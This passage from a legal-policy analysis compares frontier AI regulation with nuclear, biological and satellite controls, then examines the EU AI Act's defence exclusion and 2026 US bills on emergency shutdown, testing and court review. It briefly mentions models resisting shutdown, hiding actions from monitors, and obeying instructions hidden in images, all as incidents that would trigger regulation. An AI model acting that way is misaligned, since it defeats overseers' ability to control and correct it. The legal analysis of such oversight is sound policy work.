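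A formal directive would have given Planet an official decision to challenge. Commerce might have answered that the company had accepted shutter control in its licence. CJR considers such orders largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because they bind a satellite company, not a news publisher. That seems too confident, since companies that sell information also have free speech rights, and no court has ruled on shutter control. If Planet's satellites were in Tier 1, the government could not have used shutter control against them. Officials avoided these questions by making a request instead, as the NSA did with cryptography research.

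### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI, unlike the atomic bomb, is a private technology. In 1946, Congress could create a government monopoly on nuclear technology without taking anyone's business. To do the same with AI, it would have to take control of companies that already have customers, investors and free speech claims, and it might have to compensate them. Satellites are a closer comparison, because the government relies on private satellite companies and can influence them as a large customer.

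A thief can also copy an AI model's weights in hours without removing the original, which isn't possible with nuclear material. The biological rules have a similar problem, because they cover samples of a virus and genetic material that can produce it, but not the text of its genetic sequence, which researchers may already have published. Rules on storing and transferring a model therefore work best before its developer releases the weights.

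*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that published weights increase a government's control, because no supplier can withdraw a model the government already holds. That is true of the government's own use, but it doesn't help the government stop a criminal or a foreign army from using the same weights.

The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors and fewer than 300 organisations registered to handle select agents, so inspectors can visit them all. Inspectors can't visit everyone who uses an AI model, but they could inspect the few developers that train the most capable ones, which makes duties on developers more practical than duties on users.

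Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is the specialised chips used to train large models, and Mark and Scher compare these chips to fissile material. Officials can count chips and track large shipments, but the same chips also run weather forecasts and shopping sites. Once a developer has trained a model, people can run copies of it with far fewer chips. Chip controls could therefore support a licensing law for training but couldn't recover a published model.

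Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the nuclear comparison because AI "is not itself a weapon" but a tool for automation or supporting decisions. This is a good objection to placing all AI research under a system like Restricted Data, but a weaker objection to placing a model that can break into a network by itself under one. They also point out that American engineers developed ways to set limits on nuclear risks during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so military competition doesn't require a country to abandon civilian safety standards.

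The timing of legislation gives less reason for pessimism. Congress took nuclear technology away from the Army after the Army had built and used the bomb. Grogan thinks the nature of AI will bring it under government authority, as happened with earlier dual-use technologies, and expects a lasting split between commercial and classified AI. Nuclear power and weapons split in roughly that way. But Congress chose civilian control over the War Department's bill in 1946, and chose to allow private reactors in 1954. Congress would be legislating on AI while private companies still run it, but after the armed forces have come to rely on it.

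| | Nuclear technology | Dangerous germs | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds civilian authority | A commission, first over everything and since 1975 over civilian safety | The CDC and the Agriculture Department | The Commerce Department |
| What the military can override | Its own reactors need no civilian licence if the President authorises them | Very little, since its laboratories must register | The Defense Secretary can have images restricted under some licences |
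| What courts have done | Kept safety rules federal but let states keep other powers | Very little | Never ruled on shutter control |
| Whether the statute lasted | Yes, after major changes in 1954 and 1974 | Yes, since 2002 | Yes, since 1992, though officials have bypassed its crisis power |
| What it suggests about durability | A statute can last for decades if it separates civilian from military uses, but the military exemption may grow | Civilian rules can bind the military if Congress includes it from the start and inspectors can stop its work | Legal safeguards do little when the government can buy a company's silence or ask for it |

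## The defence exclusion in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states and overrides conflicting national law. But under Article 2(3), it doesn't apply to AI systems "where and in so far as" companies or governments sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers private contractors as well as ministries.

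The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a narrower exclusion in 2021. Its draft excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a briefing by the civil society group ECNL. National governments wanted to exclude national security too. The final text follows the position of the Council, where those governments vote, according to *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024). The national security exclusion matters most for intelligence agencies, which may use AI to monitor people in their own countries.

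### What "exclusively" means

EU laws begin with numbered recitals that explain their purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals can't override them. Recital 24 deals with systems that have more than one use.

| Situation | The developer | The organisation using the system |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a system that a company built only for it | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
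| A company sells one system to the police and to an intelligence agency | Must comply | The police must comply, but the agency's use is outside the Act |
| An army starts using a civilian system | Must still comply for its civilian product | The army's use is outside the Act |
| A rescue service borrows a military system | The recital adds no duty | Must make sure the system complies, unless it already does |

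A company therefore can't escape the Act by finding one military customer, and an army can buy a commercial product without coming under the Act. Read alone, the recital's last sentence would exempt a civilian system from the Act as soon as an army used it. A developer shouldn't rely on that reading, because the words "in so far" in Article 2(3) limit the exclusion to the army's own use.

The rule for borrowed systems could be hard to comply with. If an army lends a rescue service a system that searches drone footage for people, and the service uses it for a week to find flood victims, the service becomes responsible for meeting whatever rules apply to that type of system. It has to do this even though it didn't build the system and the documentation may be secret.

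National security, which the Act excludes, is also hard to separate from law enforcement and public security, which it covers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has described national security as protecting a state's essential functions against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in similar terms. A developer can't always know which kind of threat its customer will face. Border guards might use the same face recognition system to look for a terrorist suspect and to check for forged passports. Because of the word "exclusively" in the exclusion, the passport checks should bring the system under the Act.

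Vogiatzoglou concludes that developers selling for both public and national security uses will need at least two types of system. That seems overstated, because the recital lets an intelligence agency use a system that complies with the Act. A developer needs a separate version only if the agency wants something the Act forbids or something too secret to document.

### Why the exclusion exists

The EU can act only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act is based mainly on the power to regulate the EU's internal market. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

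For military and defence uses, the recital adds that the treaty has separate provisions on defence policy and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. This argument is reasonable for weapons but less convincing for an army's payroll software, which the Act also excludes. The international law of armed conflict also doesn't require developers to document and test their models the way the AI Act does.

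Some other laws still apply to systems that the AI Act excludes. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, as Vogiatzoglou notes, so someone wrongly targeted by an intelligence agency could still bring a human rights claim.

### *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*

Governments had already tried to use Article 4(2) to keep security measures outside EU law. British law let ministers make phone and internet companies send the intelligence agencies bulk data on who contacted whom, when and from where. French and Belgian law made companies keep such data about all their customers. Campaigners challenged these laws in national courts, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court ruled on both sets of cases on October 6, 2020.

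The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *La Quadrature du Net* that EU privacy rules applied to government orders to phone companies. It rejected the governments' argument that the orders were exempt because their purpose was national security. The privacy directive excluded "activities of the State" in defence and state security, but the Court read this to mean only what state authorities do themselves. An order to a phone company regulates the company's activity, so it stayed within EU law. The directive also let governments restrict privacy for national security on certain conditions, which would have been pointless if every such restriction fell outside the directive.

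The Court then ruled against the bulk transfers in *Privacy International* and against keeping everyone's data as a routine precaution. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a country facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may still order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, if a court or an independent body can review the order. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court used this exception to let general data retention continue. A government can therefore lose the argument that EU law doesn't apply and still keep much of its security measure.

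The Court would probably accept the AI Act's exclusion as written, although Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that it contradicts these rulings because it covers private companies as well as governments. In 2020 the Court was interpreting the wording of one directive, which it contrasted with a 1995 data protection law that had excluded security work no matter who carried it out. Article 2(3) of the AI Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", which is much closer to the 1995 law.

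The rulings are more useful against a government that tries to stretch the exclusion. If France ordered a developer to stop telling the Commission about incidents involving its public model, the order would regulate a private company in a field that the AI Act covers. France couldn't exempt the order from EU law just by citing national security.

### One model sold to the public and to an army

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model on its own lacks the parts, such as a user interface, that would make it a usable system. The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that legislators named models when they meant to exclude them.

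Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public in Germany, and the German army builds a system for analysing intelligence on the same model. The army's system is excluded, but the chatbot and the model are not. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), the developer would still have to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that build on the model;
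- have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act puts further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

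These duties could lead to a dispute over flaws the army discovers. If army engineers find that the model obeys instructions hidden in photographs, the public chatbot probably has the same flaw, and the developer's duty to reduce risks would require it to deal with the flaw there. But if the flaw has caused harm only during a military operation, it is unclear whether the developer must report the incident to the Commission, because the Act excludes the system involved.

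Germany could also cite Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which says that no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article 346 protects governments, so the developer would probably need a German order before relying on it. After the 2020 rulings, the Court could review such an order. It would probably accept an order to withhold details of the operation, but an order to hide the flaw would be harder to justify.

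A general-purpose model that a company trains only for an army is a harder case. The Commission could argue that the duties for models still apply, since Article 2(3) excludes "systems". The army's government would answer that the same article preserves national powers over security, whoever carries out the work. The government would probably win, because otherwise the Commission could demand documentation about the core of a weapon that the treaties leave to member states.

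A specialised military model might avoid the Act's rules for general-purpose models without using the defence exclusion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that the definitions of a general-purpose model in the Act and the Commission's guidelines seem to leave out ESM3, a protein-design model, despite its possible use in making biological weapons. A model that only identifies tanks in satellite images would be even more likely to fall outside them.

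### Who would decide a dispute

The Act has no procedure for approving a claim to the exclusion in advance, so a developer first has to judge for itself whether the exclusion applies. For general-purpose models, only the Commission enforces the rules, through its AI Office. If it disagrees with the developer, it can demand information, order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

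National authorities supervise most AI systems. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. In the German example, the AI Office would therefore supervise the chatbot as well as the model. The Office can inspect a company's premises but relies on national authorities, and if necessary the police, to help it get in, so a government that wanted to protect its army's secrets would have to help the inspectors.

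A national court hearing a dispute can ask the Court of Justice what Article 2(3) means. The answer binds other national courts that face the same issue, but the court that asked still decides the case. The Commission can also sue a government that misuses the security exception in Article 346, and the Court of Justice then gives its ruling in private. As of December 2026, the Court doesn't appear to have ruled on the AI Act's defence exclusion, so it is unclear how much proof it would demand from a government that called a use "national security".

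### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The July amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but left the defence exclusion alone. They mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready, and by October the standards bodies had published only one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

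| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The Act's scope, including the defence exclusion, and the first bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
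| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules for frontier models became enforceable only four months ago (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Disputes over high-risk systems that police and intelligence agencies share are unlikely to reach the courts before 2028.

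### The European and American methods

Article 2(3) of the AI Act sets out in advance where the EU's civilian rules stop, so a European developer can check it before signing a military contract. In the United States, officials and judges have mostly decided this afterwards, through measures such as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the lawsuits that followed. The Commission also can't extend the EU exclusion by announcing that frontier AI has become a military matter, because the exclusion depends on what a system is sold or used for.

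A government could still take a commercial system outside the Act's rules for AI systems by buying exclusive rights to it for its army, because the system's use would then be exclusively military. The Pentagon did something similar in 2001, when it bought up satellite images of Afghanistan.

The AI Act draws a clearer line around military AI than California's SB 53 does, partly because it exempts more. SB 53 can apply even to a model built only for the Pentagon, but the AI Act sets no requirements for a system that only an army uses. The EU had less choice than the US Congress would have, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, while the US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

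Other countries have made similar exclusions, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It notes that governments often don't publish any separate rules they have for military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist.

The AI Act also can't protect Europeans from American security powers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe, but it doesn't require an American company to keep offering them.

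## Drafting a statute to last, with a worked example

Congress could follow the European Union and specify in a frontier AI law where its civilian rules stop applying. Unlike the EU, Congress could also limit the security powers that officials might use to get around the law. Several proposals from 2026 include parts of this approach.

### The federal proposals

Two of the proposals come from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would make large AI companies keep a working way to shut down their models, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it.

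| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced, in committee | Introduced, apparently no vote yet |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| What triggers an order | No such order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown |
| How long an order lasts | No such order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
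| Notice to Congress | Yearly summary of incidents | Within 3 days of an order | Report on each order, no deadline |
| Court review of an order | No such order | Only after a final order, with a narrow exception | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| When the safety-plan or shutdown duties expire | After three years | No expiry date | No expiry date |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the shutdown power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, the Secretary can use this power only after an incident has occurred, but a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system can count as an incident even if it causes no damage.

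Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill had not reached a floor vote by September 20 and still appears to be pending. Giving the testing to the NSA could weaken civilian enforcement, because officials can classify the results.

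Anthropic has proposed a power to stop deployments too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June the company called for testing modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Anthropic published the proposal alongside Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI's blueprint from the same month would also require testing before release, but the government's testers couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. Neither proposal is a bill, so Congress would still have to write the rules on waivers, secrecy and court review.

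### A clear grant of authority

When a statute names an agency's powers, officials have less need to stretch its general wording. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", so a developer could hardly argue that Congress meant to cover only models for sale.

Leaving a law's definitions until later can leave them unsettled for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later, as Khan points out, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The argument against precise wording is that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law.

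Congress could state the agency's powers precisely and let the agency adjust which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act does this, but officials may only raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. An administration that disliked the law could raise them so that it covered fewer developers. It would have to argue that the new thresholds still covered the developers who pose catastrophic risks, and the change could not take effect for 180 days.

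The agency also needs a basis in statute. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress created by statute, has lasted about sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed only under an executive order, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American phone companies.

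The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the commentary, the post has no fixed term or budget and doesn't require Senate confirmation. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't protect this official from dismissal, but it could still require confirmation and provide money for staff.

### A stated relation to security powers

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A President who imposed one would be acting in Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest, and he would have little claim to override rules about companies.

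Officials could try to avoid section 8 by giving a different reason for their actions. Commerce based its June letter to Anthropic partly on the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would gain access. It could send the same letter again and deny that it was responding to an imminent catastrophe. The bill covers actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground, so a judge could question the official reason, but the developer would need evidence of the real one.

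Congress could instead cover every federal order that limits access to a frontier model for security reasons. That would be harder to evade, but it would also catch ordinary sanctions on a hostile buyer. A better compromise would apply the procedure to any order that restricts a model's general release, whatever the stated reason, and leave officials free to block named foreign customers.

Exclusivity also has a drawback in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that Commerce would be the only agency allowed to act against a model, and that the bill doesn't explain how Commerce should coordinate with the FBI, the Pentagon or the government's cyber defence agency. Those agencies could still conduct investigations and defend their networks.

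The two July bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law can authorise a restriction on the same ground unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. To act under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would therefore have to say it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act second, a court might apply it anyway, because one Congress can't bind the next, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012).

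### A narrow defence exclusion

The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusion for military use. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to shut down a model that the Navy was using, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but not the Defense Secretary. The President could settle a dispute between his departments, but his lawyers could argue that Congress had interfered with his command of the armed forces. Excluding military operations from the Act would remove much of that argument.

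An exclusion is risky because it can grow, as the exemption for military reactors may be doing. To keep it narrow, Congress should exclude a particular military use rather than every model the military buys. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. A developer that deploys a model under a duty of confidentiality for national-security reasons may delay publishing its transparency report, but must send the report to Commerce by the time of deployment. The delay has no end date, so the report can remain unpublished for as long as the model stays secret.

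The definitions of catastrophic risk in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." A developer might therefore test whether criminals could misuse a military model but not whether the Air Force's own plans for it were safe. A narrower exclusion would leave the choice of target to commanders but still require the developer to test whether the model follows their instructions.

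### Waivers with time limits and notice

A waiver gives the President a lawful way to act quickly, which makes it harder for him to claim that he has to disregard the statute. But officials may use it routinely. A time limit doesn't prevent that if the same official can keep renewing the waiver. President Carter, for example, declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and Presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

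Neither July bill has a waiver of its safety duties, but the FRONTIER Act's rules on final shutdown orders would be a good model for one. Each order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new written finding based on current facts. Four congressional committees get a copy within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. For a defence waiver, Congress should add the armed services and intelligence committees to the recipients.

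Under *Chadha*, Congress can't let one committee cancel a waiver, but it could let the Defense Secretary renew a waiver once and require a joint resolution for any extension beyond that. The objection is that Congress might be too slow or divided to extend a waiver that the armed forces need.

### A route to court when the evidence is secret

A company's lawyers need a security clearance to read classified evidence, though federal judges don't. The FRONTIER Act gives developers an administrative hearing on an emergency order and entitles them to "all information on which the Secretary relied", but it has no procedure for classified information. If the Secretary relied on a secret NSA test, officials would probably refuse to disclose it, and the bill doesn't settle whether the order would then fail.

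Congress could require the government to show the evidence to the company's cleared lawyers, provide an unclassified summary detailed enough for the company to answer, or defend the order without that evidence. Because of *Fazaga*, the statute would have to state that this procedure replaces the state secrets privilege.

One objection is that cleared lawyers couldn't discuss the evidence with the company's engineers, who are most likely to spot a mistake in a test. The company could reduce that problem by getting clearances for a few engineers. The President's lawyers would also cite *Egan* against any law that made him reveal secrets, though that objection is weaker if the government can always protect a secret by withdrawing the order. The clearance system would need money too, because usable arrangements for sharing classified information in model evaluations don't yet exist, according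 to Khan.

A statute also needs someone willing to sue when the President isn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who sign up to receive reports could sue developers that break the reporting and audit duties. This is the best safeguard in these bills against the kind of non-enforcement that happened with the TikTok law. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, and the U.S. Attorney General could probably end that case by suing first and settling for a small sum. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve the settlement after hearing from the state.

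### Findings on the security interest

Congress can include findings that explain why it passed a law. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court gave weight to Congress's predictions about China, so findings based on hearings and test results could help defend a testing duty. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act despite extensive findings about the economic effects of violence.

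If Congress declares in its findings that frontier AI is "vital to national defence", government lawyers will quote that line to justify a Defense Production Act order or a claim to deference. Congress should instead find that civilian testing and reporting protect national security because they uncover flaws before an enemy does. Neither July bill contains findings.

### Severability

A severability clause is meant to keep the rest of a statute in force if a court strikes down one part. It would protect a testing duty if a judge held that requiring public summaries violated free speech. Courts usually try to save the rest even without such a clause, so its absence from both July bills is only a modest weakness.

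*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a court could strike down the FRONTIER Act's federal transparency duties and leave its ban on similar state laws in force. An ordinary severability clause would make that result more likely, because it is meant to preserve the rest of the statute, including the ban. Congress needs to make the ban depend on the duties, so that states regain their powers if a court strikes the duties down. Developers would then have less reason to challenge the duties, since winning would bring back California's SB 53.

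The link should also apply when the statute first takes effect. Khan warns of a gap if federal law displaces state rules before the federal system is ready. The FRONTIER Act does not delay its ban on state duties, but it would give developers at least a year to publish their federal safety plans. Congress could keep the state laws in force until those plans are due.

### A duty to restore civilian oversight

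Emergency arrangements can continue because nobody ends them. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to cancel an order once the danger has passed and to answer a developer's request for cancellation within 14 days. A waiver could work the same way. When the waiver ended, the civilian agency would test the model, the developer would publish any report it had delayed, and officials would review what they had classified.

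One objection to such a duty is that late tests can't prevent earlier harm. Another is that publishing on a fixed date could reveal a weakness that forces still depend on, though the rule could allow a further delay for specific facts that remain secret. Officials might also ignore the duty. Automatic expiry is therefore safer than an instruction to restore oversight, because the civilian rules return without anyone having to act.

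### One law and three events

Suppose Congress requires developers to test a model before release, report serious incidents to a civilian agency within 72 hours, publish a safety summary, and get the agency's consent to deploy, which can take 60 days. The law covers military versions but has no rules on security powers, secrets or emergencies.

| Duty | Export order on the model | Classified military version | Wartime claim that delay harms operations |
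|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Survives, but foreign testers need a licence | Survives, but only cleared inspectors can check | At risk, because a judge may let use begin first |
| Report within 72 hours | Survives | Survives through a secure channel | Survives |
| Publish a safety summary | Survives, perhaps without some technical details | Survives for unclassified facts | Probably survives with some facts removed |
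| Get consent to deploy | Consent is valid but may be useless | Legally valid, but the President can direct the agency | Most likely to give way |

In the first event, Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use the model. The developer can still test it with American staff and report incidents, because giving a report to an American official in Washington isn't an export. But the civilian agency's approval under the new law doesn't replace the export licence, so a developer that can't sort its users by nationality may have to keep the model offline. A clause applying the new law's procedure to any restriction on general release would give the developer grounds to challenge Commerce's order.

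In the second event, the Air Force pays for a secret version. The testing duty still applies, but a regulator may be unable to prove a breach in open court. The consent rule is a general rule made in advance, so Congress probably has the power to impose it. But the agency's head answers to the President and could approve the model without a serious review. Requiring the head to send written reasons to congressional committees wouldn't guarantee a serious review, but the committees would have a record of why the model was approved.

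In the third event, a foreign state is attacking American air defences and commanders want a new model at once. Reporting an incident afterwards doesn't slow them down, so the President has little reason to suspend that duty. He has a much better argument against waiting 60 days for consent. If the Defense Production Act was still in force and the Pentagon used it to demand immediate delivery, a developer that skipped the tests to comply could also cite the Act's liability shield.

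A waiver would keep most of the law in force. It could let the Defense Secretary suspend the waiting period for one named model in one named operation for 30 days, with notice to Congress within three days. While the armed forces used the model, the developer would run the tests and tell commanders about any failure. The public version would still need tests and consent before release.

### Why interim relief matters

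The June 2026 export order lasted 18 days. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's supply-chain designation 206 days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it. At that pace, a court would have decided the June case more than six months after Commerce withdrew the order.

Interim relief is a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued in California, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which stayed in force throughout the case. These early rulings determined which measures applied to Anthropic until the final rulings.

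To get interim relief, a company usually has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm a later judgment can't repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour it. In a security case, the government can cite the risk of an attack as a harm of granting relief. The company can reply that it may never recover its lost sales, because the federal government is generally immune from suits for lost profits.

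The FRONTIER Act would make early relief harder to get. It bars courts from reviewing the first, provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The developer has 10 days to request an administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The Secretary then has 30 more days to decide, so the process could take 40 of the order's 45 days. An order like the one in June could end before any judge could review it, and if no final order followed, a court might never review it. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, though.

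The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which is close to the argument Anthropic won on in California. A court might read the exception broadly after *Webster v. Doe*, but the developer could spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the judge may hear the case.

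The argument for the delay is serious. If a model is helping someone attack hospitals and a judge lifts the order by mistake, people could die. But Congress could let the Secretary act at once and still require a judge to review the evidence within 14 days. A similar limit already applies in federal court, where a restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

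The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner, by petitioning the D.C. Circuit straight after an order. But it sets no deadline for the court, and the shutdown order has no end date. If the court refused interim relief and took as long as it did over Anthropic's designation, the model could be offline for more than half a year.

Regulators need interim relief too, because testing a model after the armed forces have come to depend on it may be too late. Congress can make that relief easier to get. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish, because it read the Endangered Species Act as leaving judges no room to weigh the costs. If Congress wrote a testing duty the same way, courts could block an untested model before deployment. But Congress exempted the dam the following year, so a duty that rigid would probably need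 an emergency waiver to last.
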